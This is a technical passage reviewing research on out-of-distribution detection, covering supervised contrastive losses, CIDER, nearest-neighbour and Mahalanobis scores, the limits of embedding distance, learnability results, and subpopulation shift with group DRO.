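The ImageNet average combines results that went in opposite directions. With nearest neighbours, SupCon cut the FPR95 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, from 60% to 30%, but raised it on Textures from 11% to 16%. Texture images mostly lack distinct objects, so perhaps the cross-entropy network had kept surface detail that SupCon discarded, but the experiment does not test this.

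The two networks differed in more than the loss function. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues trained the SupCon network for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100. On ImageNet, the SupCon network trained for 700 epochs and classified 79.1% of images correctly, against 75.1% for the cross-entropy network. Khosla and colleagues had reached 78.2% with cross-entropy on the same architecture, so the detection test could have used a stronger cross-entropy network. Using the weaker one may have inflated the benefit credited to SupCon.

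Changes made after training can improve detection nearly as much as a new training loss. OOD images sometimes produce unusually large embedding values, so Sun and colleagues capped such values in the ImageNet embeddings before measuring distances. This cut the FPR95 of KNN+ from 38.47% to 26.45% without retraining.

*OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues, 2023) shows how results differ between near and far OOD images. It compares training on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy to training with SupCon plus a term that pulls embeddings towards learned class prototypes. Over ten OOD sets, the contrastive version cut the average FPR95 from 23.02% to 14.49%. About two thirds of this gain came from two far OOD sets, MNIST digits and iNaturalist photographs. On CIFAR-100, a near OOD set, the FPR95 was 40.73% with cross-entropy and 41.03% with the contrastive version.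 On Tiny ImageNet, also near, it fell by only one percentage point.

These near-OOD figures are fairly close to those from other groups. KNN+ wrongly accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images, and Winkens and colleagues' method accepted 39.9%. Showing a fox to a cat-and-dog classifier is much more like the CIFAR-100 test than a test on house numbers.

### What CIDER added

Ming and colleagues reported the next large improvement with CIDER. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs with each of three methods. Average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 46.89% for CIDER, 60.22% for KNN+ and 67.16% for SSD+. Average AUROC differed much less, at 87.67% for CIDER and 86.14% for KNN+.

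CIDER was designed to move the classes apart, and on CIFAR-10 it did. The table gives the average angle between two class prototypes and between an image and its class prototype. The last column shows how much farther OOD images lie from their nearest prototype than ID images do.

| Loss | Between classes | Within a class | Extra angle for OOD images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
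| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

Ten evenly spread classes would be about 96° apart, so CIDER closed more than half the gap that SupCon had left. But the wider angles barely affected detection on CIFAR-10, because moving OOD images farther out changes few decisions once most of them are far enough away to reject. In the same study, the average FPR95 was 13.66% for KNN+ and 12.95% for CIDER. The KNN+ result differs by more than that between papers, since Sun and colleagues had measured 11.07% on the same five datasets with a larger batch size and a different k.

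On CIFAR-100, where the lead was large, Ming and colleagues also tested the two terms of the loss separately. The dispersion term alone performed near chance, with an AUROC of 54% and a classification accuracy of 2%, because it moves prototypes apart without tying images to them. The compactness term alone did about as well as SupCon, and the next table shows the effect of adding dispersion to it.

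| OOD set | Compactness only (AUROC) | Both terms (AUROC) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 91.33% | 95.16% | +3.83 |
| Places365 | 79.63% | 73.43% | −6.20 |
| LSUN | 85.75% | 96.33% | +10.58 |
| iSUN | 84.45% | 82.98% | −1.47 |
| Textures | 87.21% | 90.42% | +3.21 |
| Average | 85.67% | 87.67% | +2.00 |

LSUN accounts for the whole improvement in average AUROC, and over the other four sets the average fell slightly. The individual results therefore give less support to the conclusion Ming and colleagues draw from the average, that dispersion is the key to good detection. On Places365, CIDER scored 73.43%, below both SupCon detectors (77.58% for KNN+ and 79.90% for SSD+). LSUN, Places365 and iSUN all contain scenes, so the type of picture doesn't explain why dispersion helped on LSUN and hurt on the other two.

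Some of this may be chance, since each method's results in the table come from a single network. When Ming and colleagues trained CIDER three times, the standard deviation of its FPR95 was 8.5 points on iSUN and 5.1 on LSUN. The average FPR95 over the five sets was more stable, at 46.45% with a standard deviation of 2.0, so random variation in CIDER's training cannot explain its 13-point lead over KNN+. On Places365, the mean AUROC over the three runs was 72.97%, which suggests that the poor result there was not due to chance.

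Tuning may explain some of the lead, because the 46.89% comes from a prototype-update setting (α = 0.5) that gave the lowest average FPR95 on these same five test sets. The effect is probably small, since other settings remained competitive.

CIDER's results also weaken the case for nearest neighbours over the Mahalanobis score. On SupCon embeddings of CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 7 points lower than the Mahalanobis score. On CIDER embeddings, the Mahalanobis score had the lower FPR95, at 44.39% against 46.89%. The better score therefore depends on the training loss, and comparing losses with only one score can favour one loss over another.

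### How much comes from the loss itself

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, came closest to isolating the effect of the loss by keeping everything else the same. They trained separate ResNet-50 networks with cross-entropy, SupCon and MoCo, a label-free contrastive method. Every network trained for 300 epochs in batches of 256 and produced 128-dimensional embeddings, scaled to length 1. They generally averaged the results over eight runs.

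The experiments used two scores, the Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class and kernel density estimation (KDE). KDE places a small bump of probability on every training embedding and adds the bumps up, without using the labels. The table shows the AUROC for the four most familiar pairs.

| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis: cross-entropy / SupCon | KDE: cross-entropy / SupCon |
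| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.1% / 95.0% | 95.0% / 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.5% / 90.2% | 88.3% / 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 85.8% / 81.8% | 85.3% / 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.1% / 74.6% | 72.6% / 73.6% |

SupCon had the higher AUROC on fourteen of the sixteen pairs, which included digits and pictures of clothing, with the Mahalanobis score, but on only five with KDE. The gains were mostly modest. If each network uses its better score, SupCon leads by one or two points on three of the four pairs in the table and trails by three points on the fourth.

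On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, SupCon's advantage over cross-entropy under the Mahalanobis score was 1.5 points in the study by Keshtmand and colleagues and 17 points in the study by Sehwag and colleagues. The SupCon networks did about equally well in both studies, but the cross-entropy network reached 73.1% in the first and only 55.3% in the second. One possible reason is that Keshtmand and colleagues trained the cross-entropy network with fixed-length embeddings, which removes what Koromilas and colleagues regard as the main difference between the two losses. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to contrast between images may therefore come from keeping all embeddings the same length.

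The comparison could also have been slightly unfair to SupCon. The other studies trained it for longer and in batches of 512 or 1,024 images, which give each anchor more positives and negatives. Ming and colleagues found that CIDER beat SupCon at every batch size they tried, but they did not make the same check for cross-entropy.

Keshtmand and colleagues attribute the weak KDE results to the larger number of directions in which contrastive embeddings vary. Without class labels to show which directions matter, an OOD image can resemble the training data along irrelevant ones. They measured more such directions for SupCon than for cross-entropy on every dataset except CIFAR-100. KDE is closely related to the nearest-neighbour score, so its better results with cross-entropy are hard to reconcile with the large gains of KNN+. Possible explanations include unequal training in the KNN+ experiments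 and the different embeddings.

MoCo's performance depended heavily on the kind of OOD image. With the Mahalanobis score and CIFAR-10 as ID data, it did better than cross-entropy on house numbers (90.8% to 89.1%) but much worse on CIFAR-100 (78.4% to 87.5%). Keshtmand and colleagues also found that OOD images tended to be mistaken for the least distinctive known classes, whose embeddings were distributed most like those of the whole dataset.

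Network size and training length matter a great deal for some methods. Ming and colleagues rebuilt the combination of SimCLR and cross-entropy with a ResNet-18 and trained it for 500 epochs. It reached an AUROC of 86.7% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and Places365 as OOD data. Winkens and colleagues had reported 95.3% on the same datasets, using their wide network, larger batches and more than twice as many epochs. This 8.6-point difference is larger than most of the gains claimed for new losses.

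Training length seems to matter less for SupCon than for label-free training. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (2024) reports that the number of epochs had no significant effect on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, while Sehwag and colleagues found that epochs and batch size were important for label-free training. So the extra 400 epochs that SupCon received on CIFAR-10 may not have helped it much, but these results don't show how much a cross-entropy network would gain from them.

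Studies differ on the best temperature. On the same CIFAR pair, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* found that SupCon's AUROC tended to rise with temperature. Winkens and colleagues got their best results with SimCLR at a temperature of 1, and a temperature of 0.01 reduced detection to roughly chance on several pairs. Ming and colleagues found low temperatures best for CIDER, perhaps because its temperature also sets the assumed tightness of each cluster.

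### Prototype methods since CIDER

In 2025, Zou and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 43.52% on CIFAR-100 with a method that fixes evenly spread prototypes before training. Their own run of CIDER gave 48.89%, but their method's average AUROC was only 0.4 points higher than CIDER's. Ming and colleagues had measured an FPR95 of 44.39% for CIDER with the Mahalanobis score, which is less than one point above Zou and colleagues' result. The new method's shorter training time is a clearer benefit than its improvement in detection.

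For six of the earlier methods, Zou and colleagues report the same average FPR95 as Ming and colleagues to two decimal places, so they presumably copied these values rather than training the networks again. Four of the six use networks trained without a contrastive loss, three of them with cross-entropy for 200 epochs. A table that reuses these values therefore compares a method from 2025 with cross-entropy networks that trained for less than half as long.

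Kasarla and colleagues tested embeddings whose prototypes follow a tree of the classes, using thirteen scoring functions on thirteen datasets. They report that the embeddings outperformed existing approaches, including contrastive ones, when the training data and network architecture were the same. Testing many scores helps guard against a problem seen in CIDER's results, where the choice of score changes the ranking of methods. They left out Mahalanobis scores because these assume Euclidean space.

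Seifi and colleagues tried to improve near-OOD detection by creating artificial OOD examples during training. They take the embedding of a training image, find the most similar embedding from another class, and mix the two. For the cat-and-dog classifier, this would produce points between the most dog-like cats and the most cat-like dogs. The loss then pushes these points away from the known classes.

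Using artificial OOD images cut the FPR95 from 41.03% to 36.04% against CIFAR-100, and from 30.95% to 25.55% against Tiny ImageNet. These near-OOD gains were larger than those from switching from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss. The average FPR95 over all ten sets improved by only one point, because detection became worse on several far sets, including house numbers and textures. Using real OOD images from another dataset instead gave an average FPR95 of 12.01%, but almost the same result against CIFAR-100 as the artificial images.

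### Text

*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applies the same approach to language, using pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Here the contrastive loss adapts an existing embedding rather than creating one from scratch.

*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) creates artificial OOD sentences by replacing words in the training text with random ones. A separate network learns to reject these sentences. Training it with cross-entropy and a contrastive loss worked best on every dataset tested. One alternative was a penalty that pushes the predicted class probabilities for artificial sentences towards equality, but this affects only the output, while the contrastive loss also arranges the embedding.

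As Seifi and colleagues found with images, contrastive training worked well when it had something unfamiliar to contrast with the known classes. The result is less informative about SupCon on its own, because every version compared used artificial OOD text.

### Is it still worth training with SupCon from scratch?

The main studies trained their networks only on the ID dataset, but engineers now often start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images. Sun and colleagues included an early example, a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned on ImageNet with ordinary cross-entropy. With nearest neighbours, its average FPR95 over the four ImageNet test sets was 38.0%, about the same as the 38.5% of the ResNet-50 trained with SupCon for 700 epochs.

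The transformer wrongly accepted 7% of iNaturalist images and 40% of textures, while the SupCon network accepted 30% and 16%. The networks also differed in architecture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining. It does show that a detector can match KNN+ on ImageNet without contrastive training. The choice of score still mattered, because the Mahalanobis distance on the same transformer had an average FPR95 of 63%.

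Contrastive losses can also be useful for fine-tuning. Ming and colleagues took a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, froze most of it, and trained the rest for ten epochs on a hundred ImageNet classes. CIDER detected OOD images better than SupCon on all four test sets. This was an easy case because the network had already seen the classes during pretraining, but ten epochs is a small fraction of the usual amount of training.

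Large pretrained embeddings do not remove the need for labels. Yang, Kar and colleagues showed in tests of DINOv2 that a detector using such embeddings can miss most unseen classes from a familiar domain. Training a network without labels on varied images does not specifically teach it to separate two kinds of tissue that look alike. Supervised contrastive fine-tuning might help by emphasising the differences that matter for the known classes, but it could equally discard the features that distinguish the unknown ones.

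For ordinary photographs, training with SupCon from scratch now looks hard to justify on detection alone. It remains competitive with other methods that use only the training set, at least on far OOD, but papers on newer prototype methods report somewhat better results, and a fine-tuned transformer matched it on ImageNet. The case for SupCon is stronger where no suitable pretrained network exists, as with unusual sensors or some medical images, or where the pretraining data may have contained the classes meant to be unknown. Even then, a well-trained cross-entropy network with embeddings scaled to length 1 is a sensible first choice, because the fairest comparison found only a small difference between it and SupCon.

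## Where distance in the embedding misleads

Even after contrastive training, distance detectors accept many images from new classes that resemble the known ones. Li and colleagues argue that changing the loss or the scoring formula cannot fully fix this. A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, but the task is to decide whether the input came from another distribution. The two often agree, but the score can mislead when an input from another distribution has features close to the training data, or when an in-distribution input has features far from it.

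### What the score leaves out

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A distance score estimates the denominator at best. The numerator depends on foreign inputs that the engineers haven't seen.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their closeness to 0 ranks them exactly as the true ID density does, and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating lower numbers as more familiar gives 0.921. This second score describes the ID data poorly, since it rates −10 as more familiar than 0, but it detects these OOD inputs better.

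It does so only because the OOD inputs lie to the right. If they were centred on −2, closeness to 0 would still give 0.855, but the second score would fall to 0.079. The example therefore also shows why people use distance from the training data, which is a sensible guess when nobody knows on which side the OOD inputs will fall.

### Missing features and irrelevant directions

In the paper's clearest example of failure, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). It classified 95% of images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the embeddings fell almost entirely among those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training labels didn't require the network to learn what separates a cat from a dog. Softmax confidence doesn't solve this problem, because the network computes it from the same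 embedding.

To see how much of this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on embeddings of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on held-out ones. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because nearest-neighbour scores can produce curved boundaries and a linear classifier cannot. Earlier layers may also hold information that the embedding has lost. Still, a detector without any OOD examples is unlikely to do much better than a classifier trained on thousands of them.

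The other problem is that an embedding may contain the right information among many directions that don't help. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the ID and OOD embeddings together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its best result. This raised AUROC by more than ten points, and for the two transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

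The useful directions differ between OOD sets, so engineers cannot choose them in advance. Two published scores, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only ID data. On the transformers, they barely improved on the plain Mahalanobis score and sometimes did worse.

The best way to weight the directions in the embedding also varies between studies. Starting from the Mahalanobis model of a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that weights all directions equally. The model fitted the ID data less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. Sehwag and colleagues had found the opposite.

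### The remedies they tried

Li and colleagues went through the usual proposals for improving detection, and most of them helped somewhere.

Adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores depend on the same embedding, so both fail when out-of-distribution images lie among in-distribution ones in that embedding.

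Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when an image belongs to none of them. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with images from 597 other classes as outliers, became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on altered or newly collected images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that features that help detect one kind of outlier often don't help detect another, and that training for uncertainty over a wide range of images makes the classifier worse at generalising.

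A classifier can be given an extra class for inputs that belong to none of its known classes. This works when the training examples for the extra class resemble the foreign inputs that arrive later. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

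Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a network's parameters by how much predictions disagree across many plausible parameter settings. With more in-distribution data, fewer settings remain plausible and the disagreement shrinks. In a test with three classes, detection accordingly got worse as the training set grew. More training examples of cats do not make a fox any less out-of-distribution, so this kind of uncertainty cannot be the right measure of whether an input is out-of-distribution.

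Across twelve networks, the oracle's error fell slowly as network size and training data increased. For the largest network, a DINOv2 transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best practical detector still did considerably worse than the oracle.

### How far this reaches SupCon

None of these networks was trained with SupCon. Most were ordinary classifiers, and the rest were trained without labels or on images and text. Part of the argument still applies, because SupCon does no more than cross-entropy to preserve features that the labels don't need. It is also hard to know which directions matter in any embedding, including one trained without labels.

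SupCon embeddings show some sign of containing irrelevant directions. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the few-shot version of SSD+ had an AUROC 12 points higher than the ordinary Mahalanobis score. The network can learn little from a handful of examples, so the embedding probably already held useful information that the ordinary score had diluted. Keshtmand and colleagues found that SupCon embeddings usually vary along more directions than cross-entropy embeddings, which fits this interpretation.

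It is still unclear whether SupCon also loses more features than cross-entropy. The MNIST experiment with coarse labels suggests that many features survive, but every digit had appeared in training, unlike an OOD class such as a fox. The direct test would be to train two networks identically except for the loss and compare their oracles on the same OOD images.

The aeroplane, cat and truck network is also an extreme case. A network needs few features to separate three classes, and the foreign class was the one most similar to one of them. A network that must separate a hundred classes has to encode far more about each image, whichever loss it uses. The SupCon detectors trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes rejected about 60% of CIFAR-100 images at the usual threshold, so their embeddings separated many new classes from the old ones.

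### Red ink and black ink

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports a case where out-of-distribution inputs are easier to detect the more they resemble the training data, the reverse of what researchers usually assume. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

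The main test used classifiers that label skin lesions as malignant or benign. The researchers trained them on photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that contained ink or a chart. The lesions belonged to known classes, and these photographs counted as OOD because of the foreign object. The researchers called an object "similar" if its average colour was close to that of the lesions, which the classifier relies on. Red ink was similar, while black, purple and green ink were not.

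They evaluated 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations, on seven benchmarks and three network architectures. The table gives the AUROC for four methods with a ResNet-18.

| Method | Ink, similar colour | Ink, other colours | Chart, similar colour | Chart, other colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
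| Softmax confidence | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| CIDER | 73.0% | 48.3% | 66.4% | 61.6% |

Averaged over ink and charts, methods based on the network's internal features lost 7.1 points when the colour was dissimilar, and those based on its confidence lost 1.5. The confidence-based methods were close to useless on charts of any colour, so their smaller loss doesn't make them the better choice. On ink, the Mahalanobis score did better than softmax confidence when the ink was red and worse when it was any other colour.

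CIDER was the only method in the study trained with a contrastive loss. Its average drop was 14.7 points, about twice that of the Mahalanobis score, and on dissimilar ink it did slightly worse than chance. The researchers tried CIDER in a single configuration, at the network's output, but tried the Mahalanobis score at 66 places in the network and reported the best result. This difference may partly explain CIDER's low scores, but the large gap between colours gives no reason to think that contrastive training protects against the effect.

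Colour could have been merely correlated with some other difference between the photographs, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally. Turning the reddish charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%, and giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%.

In an experiment with chest X-rays, researchers trained classifiers to identify enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and used small squares of varying brightness as the foreign objects. Out-of-distribution detection was 6.3% worse for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the pattern reversed, and detection was 4.3% worse for the brightest squares. This is the study's strongest evidence that detection depends on which features the classifier has learned to use.

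The researchers' explanation is that the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to high-variance directions. In the skin networks, the directions that best distinguished similar from dissimilar colours tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large change of colour adds little to the distance. This explains why black ink goes unnoticed, but less obviously why it scores as more familiar than red ink.

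Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. These directions were identified using colour charts and the result was tested on ink, which is a fairer check than reusing the same images. Finding the directions still required examples of foreign objects, sorted by colour. Varying the colours of the training images did not reliably help, and the stronger version lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

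The ink result depends on only 22 photographs that contained red ink alone. Repeating the experiment with 25 random seeds shows that the gap doesn't depend on one particular network, but every run used the same 22 photographs. The effect also disappears at some layers. With the other two architectures, the Mahalanobis score showed almost no colour gap on charts, though it still showed one on ink. The misses would matter in practice, because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

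### What no detector can learn

These experiments leave open whether some cleverer method could detect every kind of foreign input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that none can if it learns from ID data alone. They describe a detector h by its risk,

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where α is the share of OOD inputs. If we ignore mistakes between the known classes, R_in is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects, and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable if some training procedure gets ever closer to the lowest possible risk as the ID examples accumulate. It must do so for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, and for every α.

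No detector can perfectly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs when the two distributions overlap. Suppose cats and dogs are in-distribution and foxes are not, but a fifth of all cat and dog pictures and half of all fox pictures are the same featureless blur. If the detector accepts the blur, it misses at least half of the fox pictures. If it rejects the blur, it wrongly rejects at least a fifth of the cat and dog pictures.

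| Share of foxes (α) | Risk if it accepts the blur | Risk if it rejects the blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 45% | 2% |

The right choice depends on α, and the training pictures contain no information about α. Either choice will be far from the best possible risk for some α, and more pictures of cats and dogs won't help. Fang and colleagues express this geometrically. The risk of any fixed detector, plotted against α, is a straight line. The lowest achievable risk follows the line for "accept" up to a point and then the line for "reject", so it has a bend that no single detector can match.

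Keeping the distributions apart is not enough either. When a detector trained on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs receives a new picture, it could be an ordinary dog or the only picture the OOD source ever produces. The training data are consistent with both. In the second case, accepting the picture means accepting every OOD input. A detector that avoids this risk by rejecting every picture it wasn't trained on will also reject practically all future cats and dogs.

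*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* uses this reasoning to prove that no procedure can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping distributions, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. With 10% OOD inputs, that limit is 9%, and accepting every input already achieves a risk of 10%. Fang and colleagues later proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which involves no threshold, so the problem is not due to the choice of threshold.

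Detection becomes learnable when the possible ID and OOD distributions are restricted. If every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every ID input, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. This is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1, which never accepts an OOD input and accepts more of the ID data as training examples accumulate. *A Closer Look* also proves learnability without this gap for non-overlapping distributions, if the density of either one changes smoothly and no faster than a known limit, because few inputs of one kind can then lie close to the other.

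Training can make classes that do not overlap as photographs overlap in the embedding, as happened with cats and dogs in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The theorems also concern the worst case. They rule out a detector that works on every kind of out-of-distribution input, but are little help in judging how hard it is to reject images of house numbers.

### What defenders can reply

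Li and colleagues want methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. The learnability results imply that estimating this from in-distribution data requires assumptions about out-of-distribution inputs. A defender of distance-based detection can therefore accept that distance is a proxy and ask for a better one. The assumptions can enter through the features, examples of out-of-distribution inputs, or pretraining.

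Richer features, such as those that Winkens and colleagues sought with a label-free loss, address the overlap directly. Scale also seems to help. In tests by Li and colleagues, softmax confidence wrongly accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and 56% with the largest DINOv2 network. That is a real improvement, but 56% is still poor.

Training on foreign examples helps when someone can predict roughly what will arrive. A hospital that often receives scans of the wrong body part can collect some and train on them. The keyboard and porcupine experiment supports this use, since the classifier did assign objects similar to the foreign examples to the extra class. Such training gives little protection against an input nobody thought of.

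Pretraining can be the most effective of these, partly because it can expose the network to classes that the benchmark treats as unknown. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the "unknown" classes of ImageNet-OOD come. An engineer who needs to recognise foxes can reasonably use a network that has already seen them, but the result is much weaker evidence that a network can detect classes it has never seen.

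## Keeping accuracy under subpopulation shift

Pretraining on more varied images helps a classifier with otterhounds, just as it helps a detector recognise foxes. In the *Change is Hard* benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the weakest subgroup rose consistently when they pretrained on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet, and rose again with an even larger dataset. Most research on subpopulation shift, however, tries to improve how the classifier learns from the groups in its training data.

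### How the mix affects accuracy

In the mixture model of subpopulation shift, each group g stays the same internally, but its share changes from α_g in training to β_g after deployment. A fixed classifier therefore keeps its accuracy within each group, Acc_g, and its overall accuracy becomes Σ β_g Acc_g. Suppose it gets 97% of a majority group right and 60% of a minority group. Its overall accuracy depends on the minority's share:

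- With a 5% share, accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 95%.
- With a 50% share, accuracy is 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.5%.

The drop of about 17 points is the share that moved (45 points) multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups (37 points). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for any number of groups. A shift towards easier groups raises accuracy, and the mix makes no difference if all groups are equally easy. Engineers rarely know what share each group will have in future, so most methods try to raise accuracy on the groups where it is low.

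### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues describe each input by its core features, which go with the label everywhere, and its attributes, such as background or breed. They split the probability that a classifier should learn into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The first factor, for the core features, is assumed to stay the same. The second depends on how attributes are distributed in the training data, and the third on how common each class is. This gives four basic types of shift, which often occur together.

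| Type | Problem in the training data | Cat-and-dog example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label, but only in training | Dogs mostly on grass, cats mostly indoors |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | Otterhounds are 1% of dogs |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are rare | Nine dogs for every cat |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are missing | No otterhounds at all |

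To see how a spurious correlation misleads, suppose 90% of the training dogs and 10% of the training cats are on grass. If a blurred animal could equally well be either, a grass background makes "dog" nine times as likely as "cat" under the training mix. In a district where cats go outdoors as often as dogs, the same blurred animal on grass is as likely to be a cat as a dog.

### Subgroups missing from training

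Attribute generalisation differs from the other three types because reweighting cannot help a group that has no training examples. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced a set of tests for this case. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to label Dalmatians.

Santurkar and colleagues built the tests from ImageNet, using its existing classes as subgroups of broader ones. They had to edit the WordNet tree by hand because WordNet groups words by meaning, placing "umbrella" and "roof" together under "covering" though they look different. One of the four resulting tasks, Living-17, has 17 broad classes, such as "ape" and "bear", each containing four ImageNet classes. Within each broad class, they randomly assigned some of the ImageNet classes to training and the rest to testing.

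Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases when the classifiers were tested on new subgroups. People lost little or no accuracy in a similar test, although they only had to choose between two broad classes at a time. Networks that were more accurate on familiar subgroups also tended to lose less accuracy on new ones. Retraining the last layer on images of the new subgroups recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that the embeddings lacked some of the features needed to recognise those subgroups.

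### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies Acc_g. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of these values, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever the future mix of groups. It can, however, fall below the average accuracy on the training mix. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports a skin-cancer classifier with 98.2% average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

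Two image datasets appear in most of the studies:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training birds have a matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to say whether a person's hair is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

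The smallest groups are also small in the test data, so worst-group accuracy can be imprecise. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points for one CelebA result of 88.9%. Differences of a point or two between methods on this dataset may well be due to chance.

Relying on worst-group accuracy also means assuming that the makeup of each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods. In one test, a method that had been slightly ahead on the original data dropped by about 34.7%.

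Worst-group accuracy also does not account for precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One classifier finds 30 of them and clears 98% of the healthy patients. Another finds 45 but clears only 80% of the healthy patients. If the ill and the healthy are the two groups, the second classifier raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 80%, but precision falls from 61% (30 of 49) to 19% (45 of 235). In practice, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the precision of the worst class, which they consider alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

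### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and E_g for the average over group g. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The same objective can be written with weights q_g that are never negative and add up to 1:

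min_θ max_q Σ q_g E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The two forms agree because the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The weights play the part of the unknown future shares, so the network trains for the worst possible mix. In practice, the weights change gradually:

1. The program picks a group and draws a training example from it.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small number, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
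3. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1.2 and 0.2. With η = 0.1, the group with the higher loss has 73% of the weight after ten updates for each group. If its loss then drops below the other group's, the weight begins to move back.

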